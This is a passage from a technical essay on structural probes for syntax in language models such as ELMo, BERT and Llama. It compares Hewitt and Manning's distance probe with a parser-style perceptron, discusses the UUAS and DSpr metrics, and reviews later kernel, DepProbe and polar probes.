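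- The left-to-right chain links each word to the next. It shows what a representation could score by encoding nothing but word order.
- ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector based on its spelling, with no information about context or position. It controls for what the probe can learn from the words alone.
- The decaying average replaces each layer-0 vector with a weighted average of all those in the sentence, in which a word's weight halves with each step of distance. It controls for a crude mixing of nearby words.
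- The random network passes the layer-0 vectors through an untrained recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's. It controls for the context that the architecture supplies before any training.

| Representation | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
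| Random network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

ELMo's first layer scores 17.2 points higher on UUAS than the random network, and BERT-large's layer 15 scores 22.7 points higher. These gaps are the main evidence that training on text, not just the architecture, produced the tree-like arrangement. Hewitt and Manning formed their hypothesis while studying recurrent models such as ELMo, and it held without modification for BERT, a transformer, which makes it less likely that they had fitted the idea to one network.

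Hewitt and Manning also concluded from the baselines that the probe can't simply "learn to parse" on top of any informative representation. They cite layer 0 and the decaying average, which did little better than the chain. Layer 0 is weak evidence for this, because it lacks information that any parser would need. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, and the probe has to place them at distance zero whatever *B* is. The random network is a fairer test, because its vectors depend on the rest of the sentence. It scored 10.9 points above the chain, and they found that its trees mostly departed from the chain in simple ways. The probe can evidently extract some structure from an untrained network, but far less than from a trained one.

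### How many dimensions does the tree need?

*B* need not be square. If it has *k* rows, the transformed vectors have *k* numbers each, and the rank of *B* is at most *k*. Hewitt and Manning trained probes with different values of *k* and found that accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 for all three models. They called these values surprisingly low, because the original vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

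Coenen and colleagues prove that an exact layout of a tree with *n* words needs *n* − 1 dimensions, so 64 dimensions are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. Fitting one sentence is therefore easy, but the probe has to use the same 64 dimensions for every sentence. Coenen and colleagues also show that a network could do this approximately by placing each word a random step away from its head, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

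Low-rank maps are still in use. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits one with *k* = 64 to each layer of current language models, using the same squared distance and absolute errors as in 2019.

### Why not train a parser?

Hewitt and Manning's reviewers suggested probing for each word's head, as a bilinear parser does. Hewitt and Manning accepted that other probes would parse better, and thought a deep neural network "almost certain" to do so. But they wanted to test a strict hypothesis rather than test for syntactic knowledge in general. The hypothesis was that syntactic distance is encoded for every pair of words, and that this information is a global property of the vector space.

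Multiplying out the probe's formula helps to show what makes the hypothesis strict. With *A* = *B*<sup>⊤</sup>*B*,

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = h_i^\top A h_i + h_j^\top A h_j - 2\,h_i^\top A h_j$$

The last term has the same form as a bilinear parser's score for a pair of words. A bilinear parser may use any table of weights in place of *A*, and it succeeds as long as the correct head scores highest. In the structural probe, *A* must define squared distances, and the tree fixes the target for every pair. A bilinear parser could therefore find every head even if the layout of the vectors is nothing like a tree.

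The best argument for the unusual design is that the loss is based on the researchers' hypothesis about what the space looks like, so a good score supports that particular hypothesis. Hewitt and Manning contrast their probe with an earlier, much more complex probe for phrase structure, which they say was based on less concrete hypotheses about how the information is encoded. This is a reason someone might prefer a distance loss, but it doesn't show that the loss is the best tool for measuring syntax. Hall Maudslay and colleagues later tested whether it is by training a parser with the same matrix *B*.

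Hewitt and Manning give a further reason in a footnote. Linguists disagree about which word heads certain phrases, and a probe for distances depends less on their choices. In "the dog", for example, some theories make "the" the head. Suppose a model's vectors matched those theories for both noun phrases in the example sentence. The edges would then be "chased"–"The", "The"–"dog", "dog"–"old", "chased"–"a" and "a"–"duck". Only one of the five non-root words, "old", would have the same head as in the usual tree. Three of the five undirected edges would still match, for a UUAS of 60 per cent, and DSpr would be about 0.6. Ignoring direction makes the test more tolerant of such disagreements, but a model that matched a respectable alternative theory would still lose much of its score.

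### What a positive result supports

ELMo and BERT learned from text without any syntax trees. The 2019 results support the claim that, for each model, a single linear map makes squared distances between word vectors approximate the distances between words in trees drawn by linguists. The approximation is much better than for an untrained network.

Hewitt and Manning go further in their abstract, where they report evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the vectors. With a UUAS of 82.5, a sentence with 20 edges would have three or four wrong on average. Many of the correct edges are also easy, since almost half of all true edges join neighbouring words, as the chain's score of 48.9 shows. Coenen and colleagues found systematic deviations too. They applied Hewitt and Manning's map to BERT-large and measured the squared length of true edges, which should be one. The average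 ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

A low score would have been harder to interpret, as with any linear probe. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that a probe can show only whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract.

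Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, examined which edges the structural probe misses when it is trained on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probe was far more accurate than raw vector distances, but it tended to link words because they were close together in the sentence. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words cut accuracy on that edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe also did poorly on very deep structures, and at a depth of ten it was no better than the raw vectors.

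These errors could come from the probe or from the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most edges in the training data join adjacent words, which may have biased the map. They also consider that the models might encode syntax along a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or that the models get the syntax wrong. Accuracy depended little on how predictable a word was, which is some evidence that the probe isn't just picking up familiar word sequences.

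The structural probe seems to use meaning as well as grammar. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained it on ordinary English and tested it on sentences with many of the real words replaced by made-up ones. The grammar stayed the same, so a probe that relied on syntax alone should have done equally well. They compared the probe with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common tree shape for each sentence length. BERT's DSpr was 0.078 above this baseline on ordinary sentences but only 0.037 above it on the nonsense sentences, where GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 of a baseline that links the words in a left-to-right chain. They caution that the drop may reflect a weakness of the probe and not of the models, since the probe had never trained on nonsense words.

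A high score also doesn't show that the examined model relies on the tree. For *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, including Manning, trained the structural probe and two other syntactic probes on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Across the 32 models, none of the probes' scores significantly predicted accuracy on the benchmark as a whole.

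Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual pairs from some of the hardest sets. They checked whether the probe recovered the edge that should matter, such as the one between "guests" and "donate" in the example above, and whether the model preferred the right sentence. These outcomes matched in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases. The models may be choosing the right verb without relying on the tree the probe is designed to recover, or they may encode the relevant syntax in a form the probe can't detect.

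## What happened when a parser of the same size was trained on the same vectors?

Hewitt and Manning expected a deep neural network to parse better than their structural probe. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tried a parser no bigger than the probe. It learns the same matrix *B* and uses the same formula for the distance between two words. Only the loss function differs, and they took it from a dependency parser that McDonald and others published in 2005.

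They singled out the loss partly because changing it adds no parameters. They also thought that an unfamiliar way of measuring syntax makes scores harder to interpret, since a surprising score might be due to the model being examined or only to the way it was measured.

### A loss that compares whole trees

The parser is a structured perceptron. Unlike the multilayer perceptrons in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, it has no hidden layers, and the name refers to how it learns. For each training sentence, the procedure is:

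1. Use the current *B* to predict a distance for every pair of words.
2. Find the minimum spanning tree of those distances with Prim's algorithm.
3. Add up the predicted distances along the edges of the gold tree, which is the tree the linguists drew.
4. Subtract the total along the edges of the minimum spanning tree.

As a formula,

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{(i,j)\in t} \hat d_{ij} \;-\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j)\in t'} \hat d_{ij}$$

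where $\hat d_{ij}$ is the predicted distance between words *i* and *j*, *t* is the gold tree, and *t′* ranges over all trees that connect the words.

No tree has a smaller total than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the gold tree has the smallest total. Edges in both trees cancel out, leaving the total of the gold edges the parser missed minus the total of the wrong edges it chose instead. Training therefore moves the words joined by each missed edge closer together and the words joined by each wrong edge farther apart.

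Pairs of words that aren't joined by an edge in either tree have no effect on the parser's loss. In a 40-word sentence, the structural probe's loss sets a target for all 780 pairs, while the parser's involves at most 78, the edges of the gold and predicted trees.

### Four words in a row

The two losses can disagree. For example, suppose the dependency tree of a four-word sentence is a chain with edges *a–b*, *b–c* and *c–d*. The table compares two sets of predicted squared distances. Both sets are possible, because four points in three-dimensional space can have exactly these squared distances. The distance loss is the sum of the absolute errors over the six pairs, before dividing by sentence length.

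| | True distance | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a–b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *b–c* | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| *c–d* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a–c* | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| *b–d* | 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| *a–d* | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Parser loss | | 0 | 0.1 |
| Distance loss | | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Edges recovered | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| DSpr | | 0.93 | 0.72 |

In Set 1, every pair that shares an edge is at distance 1, and every other pair is at 1.5. The minimum spanning tree is therefore the gold tree, and the parser's loss is zero. The distance loss is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5, because 1.5 is too short for each of the three pairs that don't share an edge.

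Set 2 has more accurate long distances but gives a wrong edge in the middle of the chain. Starting from *a*, Prim's algorithm adds *b* at distance 1. It then connects *c* to *a* instead of *b*, because *a–c* is 1.5 and *b–c* is 1.6. The predicted tree has a total distance of 3.5 and the gold tree 3.6, so the parser loss is 0.1. The distance loss is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3, about half that of Set 1.

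The structural probe's loss is therefore lower for the set of distances that gives the wrong tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues similarly say that the structural probe has to get the order of all the distances right to minimise its loss, while the parser only needs to place each pair "near" or "far", and Prim's algorithm then builds the tree.

Set 1 is a near-or-far pattern, and on four words it beats Set 2 on DSpr as well. Its weakness appears in longer sentences. From the first word of a ten-word chain, the true distances to the other words run from 1 to 9. The near-or-far pattern puts one word near and ties the other eight, which gives a rank correlation of only 0.55 for that word. Averaged over all the words in the chain, the correlation is about 0.70 for ten words and 0.52 for twenty, even though the pattern recovers every edge. (Ranking all the pairs in a sentence together, instead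 of word by word, gives 0.95 for four words and 0.70 for ten.)

A chain is one extreme. The other is a sentence in which every word except the root depends directly on the root. No two words are then more than two edges apart, so the near-or-far pattern loses nothing. Real sentences fall between these extremes.

### Nine languages

Hall Maudslay and colleagues published their comparison in July 2020. They examined multilingual BERT, a 12-layer version of BERT that Google trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. They used only the last layer's vectors, which have 768 numbers per word.

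The trees came from version 2.4 of Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that annotates many languages under one scheme. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used nine languages: Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. They discarded sentences of one word or more than 50 words, and cut the larger treebanks to 12,000 sentences. They trained on 80 per cent of the remaining sentences, at most 9,600 per language, and split the rest equally between development and testing.

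The parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of the nine languages, often by a wide margin. In English it was 11.1 points ahead. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine languages.

The parser's DSpr was especially low for Japanese and Arabic. This surprised the researchers, because among the nine languages only English has a larger Wikipedia than these two. They speculate that sentence length is the cause, since the Japanese and Arabic treebanks have longer sentences on average. The chain example supports this explanation, because a near-or-far pattern loses more DSpr as the sentence gets longer.

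They then tested whether the parser's low DSpr came from its raw distances or from its trees. They replaced both models' predicted distances with the number of edges between each pair of words in the predicted trees, using the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm. On Set 1, the edge counts match the true distances exactly, and DSpr rises from 0.93 to 1. On Set 2, the one wrong edge distorts the counts, and DSpr falls from 0.72 to 0.43.

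With distances recomputed this way, the large gaps for Japanese and Arabic nearly disappeared. Across the nine languages, the parser's DSpr was higher by 0.0006 on average.

It is slightly odd that the parser recovered more edges in most languages but its trees didn't give better distances. A likely explanation is that some edges affect distances much more than others. Replacing one edge of a tree changes only the distances between words on opposite sides of that edge. In a 20-word sentence, attaching a single article to the wrong word affects at most 19 of the 190 word pairs, while a mistake on an edge between two ten-word halves can affect 100. Either mistake lowers the sentence's UUAS by about five points. Perhaps the parser mostly gained edges like the article's, and a few mistakes on edges that affect more pairs offset those gains. The paper doesn't break its results down by type of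 edge, so this is a guess.

### Should only complexity separate them?

Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that, apart from some notion of complexity, the design of a probe should not differ from the design of a model for the same task. In their view, researchers should first choose the metric that best captures the linguistic structure they are looking for, and defend that choice. They can then build a lightweight model that does well on the metric, borrowing whatever methods already work. For dependency trees, this leads to a model that looks like a traditional parser.

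On this view, anyone who proposes a new metric has to show why it is worth using, and should study it separately from BERT so that readers can tell which of the two a result is about. Hall Maudslay and colleagues think nobody had made the case for using DSpr, and they tentatively recommend UUAS.

One of their reasons is that the parsing community has used UUAS for years and understands it. That seems fair, although a familiar metric can still be wrong for a new question.

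Their other reason is harder to accept. The parser clearly outscores the structural probe on UUAS, but the two nearly tie on the recomputed DSpr, and they suggest that it may be easier to get distances from a good tree than a tree from good distances. But the near tie is between two sets of distances that both come from trees, so it doesn't test this. A test would compare the distances recomputed from the parser's trees with the probe's original distances. Nor is a metric a better measure of syntax just because it separates two models.

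They also admit that the results are "not surprising in the least", since each model did better on what it had been trained for, the parser on trees and the structural probe on distances. So the experiment can't settle which metric to use, but it does show that the choice matters, because a researcher could change a conclusion about BERT by changing the loss while keeping the number of parameters the same.

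The metrics can disagree even about a single probe. On BERT-large, Hewitt and Manning's UUAS was highest at layer 15 and their DSpr at layer 16. The choice of metric can also affect larger conclusions. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages. Average UUAS was 9.3 points higher for five European languages (Czech, English, French, German and Spanish) than for the other six, which suggests that the model encodes their syntax better. But DSpr was only 0.041 higher, and the advantage disappeared when they measured improvement over a baseline.

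A year later, two of the parser's five creators, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, complicated the group's position in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, which warns against simply training a probe "as if it were a parser". A parser only has to work on the sentences people write, so it can use the meanings of words. A probe is meant to test whether BERT encodes syntax, and relying on meaning makes its results misleading. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore tested on made-up words, which is rarely necessary for an ordinary parser. Their warning allows probes and parsers to share the same loss, but it implies that a probe needs different test sentences, and ideally different training sentences too.

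### Does the parser put the trees in?

A reviewer of *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* objected that the parser's loss builds the tree constraint into the model, so researchers can no longer ask whether a probe discovered trees "organically".

Hall Maudslay and colleagues called this a valid concern but thought it applied equally to the structural probe. That probe trains on the same gold trees, converted into tables of distances. The conversion loses no information, and both models output a tree for a new sentence whatever the vectors contain.

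I think their reply is right about supervision, since both models learn from human annotation. The reviewer's argument is stronger if it is about what the scores mean. The structural probe's loss treats each pair of words separately, and training doesn't force the predicted distances for a sentence to fit together as a tree. If they do fit together on new sentences, we have learned something about the vectors. The parser's loss can't reveal this, because it can be low even for distances like those in Set 1, where *a* and *d* are as close as *a* and *c*.

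The 2020 comparison doesn't include an untrained network, which would be a more direct check because a loss that imposed trees on any vectors would also do well on an untrained network's vectors.

### The defence from geometry

Hewitt and Manning's case for DSpr depends on their hypothesis, which is about all pairs of words, not just those that share an edge. In 2020, Chi and colleagues, two of whom had created the structural probe, made this connection explicit and cited the parser comparison. They wrote that UUAS alone is insufficient for evaluating a structural probe, because a pattern that only distinguishes near pairs from far ones can get a perfect score.

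This directly answers the demand for a justification. A metric that counts only edges is a poor test of the claim that the layout of BERT's vectors resembles a tree. A perfect DSpr score is also a stricter standard than a perfect tree. If every word's distances are in the right order, the minimum spanning tree is always the gold tree, but Set 1 has a perfect tree and an imperfect order.

However, DSpr checks only the order of the distances, not their size. Suppose a probe predicts a distance of 1 for each edge of the four-word chain, 1.1 for words two edges apart, and 1.2 for *a* and *d*. Its DSpr is perfect even though *d* is hardly farther from *a* than *b* is, and its distance loss is 3.6, worse than either set in the table. A researcher testing whether squared distances match tree distances would do better to report the errors themselves, which the structural probe's loss measures.

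The argument also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the vectors hold enough information to say which words are linked. A near-or-far pattern can hold that information perfectly well, and the parser's loss is the better tool for that question. Hall Maudslay and colleagues are therefore right that DSpr needs a justification, but the hypothesis provides one. They seem wrong to suggest that the structural probe's design is unrelated to the goal of a probe, unless the only goal is to recover edges.

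### Did the parser find more syntax?

Hall Maudslay and colleagues write that, according to UUAS, existing parsing methods identified more syntax in BERT than the structural probe did. Part of this claim is well supported. Both models learn *B* from the same family of matrices, so the parser's result proves that the family contains a *B* with an English UUAS 11.1 points higher than that of the one the structural probe found. The structural probe's UUAS is therefore not the most that a linear map can recover from those vectors.

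It is less clear that BERT learned this extra syntax, because the paper reports no scores for simpler representations. Chi and colleagues do report two baselines for the structural probe on multilingual BERT. One is the left-to-right chain, and the other is an untrained copy of the model that keeps the original word and position embeddings but has random weights in the layers that mix information between words. The table shows UUAS for the four languages in both studies.

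| Language | Left-to-right chain | Untrained model | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 |

In English, the structural probe recovers 57.4 per cent of the edges from vectors whose context layers were never trained. It scores about 23 points higher on the trained model's vectors, and that gap is the evidence that the model learned syntax. In Arabic, linking each word to the next recovers 57.1 per cent of the edges, and the probe scores less than 16 points above that on the trained model's vectors.

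The parser would need the same comparison, which neither 2020 paper makes. If its loss also raised the untrained model's English score by 11 points, it would be a better parser but would provide no additional evidence about what BERT had learned. If the untrained model's score did not change, the claim of "more syntax" would be much stronger.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell filled part of the gap in 2021 by training the same parser, now called the perceptron probe, on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). One of their baselines combines static word vectors with BERT's embeddings of word positions, so it has no information about the surrounding words. On sentences with made-up words, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points above that baseline.

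This is good evidence that the parser uses something BERT adds to word identity and position. But an untrained network would be a harder baseline to beat, as it was in Hewitt and Manning's experiment. The 2021 study also doesn't provide a second comparison of the two losses, because Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the perceptron probe only on UUAS and the structural probe only on DSpr.

### The last layer

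The 2020 comparison is also limited because it used only the last layer. Chi and colleagues trained structural probes on all 12 layers of the same model and found that the seventh or eighth was best in every language. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reports the same pattern in 13 newer language models, where the quality of the structural probe rises from the embeddings to a plateau in the middle layers and then declines moderately near the output. At their best layers, the models reached a DSpr of 0.65 to 0.76 and a UUAS of 56 to 67 per cent.

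The comparison therefore used last-layer vectors, on which the structural probe is known to perform worse than on earlier layers. The last layer may still keep linked words close together but lose some of the finer arrangement of distances, which would give the parser a larger advantage there than in the middle of the network. Or the parser might gain just as much at layer seven. The 11.1-point difference was measured on one layer of one model, and I wouldn't assume that it carries over to others.

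The scores also can't be compared with the 82.5 per cent that Hewitt and Manning reported for BERT-large. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that their own experiments used a different treebank, fewer sentences and the last layer of a multilingual model.

### How equal were the two models?

The final matrices in the parser and the structural probe may have been quite different in size, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues searched at random for the best rank of *B*, learning rate and dropout rate, separately for each model and language. A full-rank *B* has 589,824 weights, while one of rank 64 has 49,152. Any difference in rank probably doesn't explain much of the result, because Chi and colleagues found that the structural probe gained nothing from ranks above about 64 or 128 on multilingual BERT, though they didn't run that test on the parser.

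In each case, the researchers kept the version with the lowest loss on the development sentences. This is a doubtful criterion for the parser, because its loss has no fixed scale. Halving every entry of *B* cuts the squared distances and the loss to a quarter without changing any of the trees. Setting *B* to zero gives a perfect loss, even though all the distances are then zero and carry no information. The search may therefore have selected small matrices over accurate ones, in which case the parser's UUAS could have been higher with a better criterion. The structural probe's loss doesn't have this problem, because its targets are actual numbers of edges, but it doesn't measure UUAS either.

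Two models with the same number of parameters may also differ in complexity. Hewitt and Liang had found that a probe's parameter count is a poor guide to how much it can memorise. The parser's loss constrains far fewer pairs of words than the probe's, so many more choices of *B* satisfy it. That may help the parser find grammatical trees, but it might also help it memorise arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang's control task for edges would be a natural way to check, but the 2020 comparison has no control task.

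Finally, "more syntax" means more undirected, unlabelled edges, which are a small part of what a parser usually predicts. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculate that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with more than a billion once each edge has a direction and one of 36 labels. Some of the 125 are also much more common than others, so a model can do fairly well by guessing the usual shapes. DSpr has the same weakness, because its true distances come from the same undirected trees.

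### What researchers use now

Later work has mostly trained with the structural probe's loss and scored with the parser's metric. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), each probe is trained on distances, as in 2019, and the paper describes UUAS as the usual way to score such a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues also train on distances and score by counting correct edges. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reports both metrics.

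The combination is a little strange given the 2020 results, because a researcher who mainly wants to recover edges could probably recover more of them by training for edges. The combination makes sense for a researcher testing the distance hypothesis who uses the tree as a readable summary of the outcome, but a low UUAS is then weak evidence about whether the edges were recoverable.

The choice of probe also affects comparisons between models. Agarwal and colleagues trained the structural probe and a probe that predicts each word's head, as a parser does, and compared how accurately the two recovered edges in the BLiMP sentences. Their accuracies had only a moderate positive correlation across models, so a model that looks good at syntax under one probe may look less good under the other. A higher-capacity variant of the structural probe, with the same kind of distance objective, agreed with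 the original much more closely. At least in this comparison, changing what the probe predicted made more difference than giving it more parameters.

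## What have later syntactic probes taken from parsing?

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argued in 2020 that a probe should borrow whatever works in parsing, as long as the probe stays small. Later probes mostly borrowed parsing's tasks and scores, and rarely its whole-tree loss, which had done very well on UUAS.

### A kernel in place of the linear map

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why BERT should encode syntax in a form that a linear map can read. They wanted a non-linear probe without the extra parameters of a neural network, and found one in metric learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learned distances. A kernel κ is a function that measures how similar two vectors are, and any suitable kernel defines a distance:

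$$d(x, y)^2 = \kappa(x, x) - 2\kappa(x, y) + \kappa(y, y)$$

If κ multiplies the transformed vectors *Bh<sub>i</sub>* and *Bh<sub>j</sub>* entry by entry and adds up the products, this is the structural probe's distance. White and colleagues got their best results with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance becomes

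$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. The probe still learns only *B*, so it has as many parameters as before. The data and the examined model also came from the 2020 comparison: Universal Dependencies trees and the last layer of multilingual BERT.

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
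|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF kernel raised UUAS in all six languages, while DSpr rose in three and fell in three. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

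That conclusion doesn't follow from the RBF results. The RBF distance between two words increases with the ordinary distance, so the two probes rank word pairs identically when they share the same *B*. The minimum spanning tree and DSpr depend only on that ranking. A linear probe with the RBF probe's *B* would return the same trees, so the improvement must come from training, which found a better *B*.

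The squared RBF distance never exceeds 2, although two words in a tree can be ten edges apart. Once a pair is far apart, moving it farther has almost no effect on the loss, so training concentrates on nearby words. White and colleagues give this as a partial explanation for the higher UUAS. Their probe therefore behaves somewhat like the 2020 parser, which only had to separate near pairs from far ones. In English, the parser had gained 11.1 points over the linear probe, and the RBF probe gained 4.8. The result is stronger evidence for the 2020 claim that the loss matters than for non-linear encoding.

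White and colleagues also tried a polynomial kernel, which can change the order of the distances, so it is a better test. Its UUAS was higher than the linear probe's by 1.7 points in English and 5.9 in Tamil, but lower in the other four languages. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) proposes a simpler design that can also change the order. It applies a non-linear function to each word's transformed vector before subtracting one vector from the other.

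Another reason White and colleagues thought the RBF kernel suits BERT is that it resembles a transformer's attention step. That step combines information from different words using weights that are exponentials of dot products between transformed vectors. If all the transformed vectors have length one, the RBF kernel has the same form, up to a constant factor. The resemblance is loose, because attention uses a different matrix for each of the two words in a product, and the probe's vectors needn't have length one.

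### DepProbe

The structural probe returns trees without directions or labels. In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) set out to recover complete trees like those a parser produces. They cite the 2020 comparison for the principle that the closer a probe comes to the full task, the better it measures the relevant information.

Their DepProbe has two matrices. *B* predicts distances between words, with a loss much like the structural probe's. *L* is a linear classifier that predicts each word's relation to its head:

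$$p(r_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(L h_i)$$

For "The old dog chased a duck", the correct relations are determiner, adjectival modifier, subject, root, determiner and object. To build a tree, DepProbe works as follows:

1. Choose the word with the highest probability of being the root.
2. Find the shortest distance between a word in the tree and a word outside it, and add that edge, pointing away from the root.
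3. Give the new word its most probable relation other than "root".
4. Repeat the last two steps until the tree contains every word.

This is Prim's algorithm with a chosen starting point, so the directions need no parameters of their own, but they all depend on the root. If *L* picks "dog" instead of "chased", the five undirected edges can still be right, but "chased" depends on "dog" and both words have the wrong head. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words with the right head, is then four out of six. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right relation.

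Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared DepProbe with a full parser in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT. They also ran DirProbe, an earlier method that gets its directions from a depth probe. The table gives average scores on the language each model was trained on.

| Model | Trained parameters | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parser | 183 million | 91 | 88 |
| DirProbe | 197,000 | 70 | none |
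| DepProbe | 127,000 | 67 | 60 |

The full parser retrains BERT along with its own weights, so this isn't a larger version of the 2020 experiment. The 28-point gap in LAS combines the effects of a better parser and better vectors.

DepProbe did about as well as the parser on determiners, auxiliaries and case markers. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues explain that only a few words fill these roles, so their vectors are similar. It did worse on relations that involve whole clauses, on rare relations and on long edges. Its accuracy on the copula was 85 per cent in English, where the copula is nearly always a form of "be", but 65 per cent in Japanese, where more words can fill the role. Some of DepProbe's success with labels may therefore come from recognising words rather than from sentence structure encoded by BERT. But DepProbe also identified many subjects, which is better evidence of syntax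 because subjects come from a large and open set of words.

The parser's task also gave the probe a practical use, which is helping to choose a training language when the target language has no annotated trees. Given two candidates, the language that gave DepProbe the higher LAS also gave the full parser the higher LAS 94 per cent of the time. The figure for choosing by a database of language features works out at 86 per cent. For cross-language parsing, the relations seem to matter most, which an undirected, unlabelled probe could not have shown. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probes' matrices between languages, good transfer correlated more strongly with similarity between relation matrices (0.73) than between distance matrices (0.68) or depth matrices (0.62).

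### Relations as angles

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) also recovers labelled, directed trees, but it starts from a guess about geometry, as Hewitt and Manning did. In its polar probe, the distance between two words indicates whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other indicates the type of link.

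For each linked pair, the probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's to get an edge vector *s*, and multiplies it by *B*. An angular loss then compares edges with each other, averaging over pairs *s* and *s′*:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \text{mean}\Big[\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\big)^2\Big]$$

The cosine is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the last term is 1 if the two edges have the same relation and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when all subject edges are parallel to each other and perpendicular to all object edges. Training minimises the structural probe's loss plus ten times this one. To label a new edge, the probe picks the relation whose average direction is most nearly parallel to the edge. It then identifies the head by whether the edge and that average direction point the same way or opposite ways.

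The polar probe takes its task and its metric, labeled attachment score (LAS), from parsing, but its loss expresses a hypothesis about the vectors. The probe can identify subjects only if a single direction fits all of them, whereas a parser can use any method that works.

The two halves of the loss conflict in ordinary sentences. If both were zero for "The old dog chased a duck", every edge would have length one and the two determiner edges would be identical. On the path from "The" to "a", those two edges would cancel, leaving only the steps from "dog" to "chased" and from "chased" to "duck". The squared distance would be 2, but the distance in the tree is 4. In "the big old dog", the two adjectives would land on the same point. So the polar layout can only be approximate, even for simple sentences. Adding the angles did not change UUAS.

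At layer 16, the best layer for all three models, the polar probe's LAS was 70.2 for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. Its LAS on Llama-2-7B was nearly double the structural probe's, but that comparison is not very informative because the structural probe was never trained on relations. Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how reliably two edges with the same relation were more alike than two with different relations, where chance is 50 per cent. The polar probe scored 95 per cent, the raw vectors 80 and the structural probe 74. They suggest that the raw vectors do well because words cluster by part of speech.

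A polar probe on an untrained language model scored 50 per cent. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as proof that the probe can't learn the relations on its own. But the score is surprisingly low, because even an untrained network normally gives "the" a recognisable vector, and "the" is almost always a determiner. The probe's training may have failed on those vectors.

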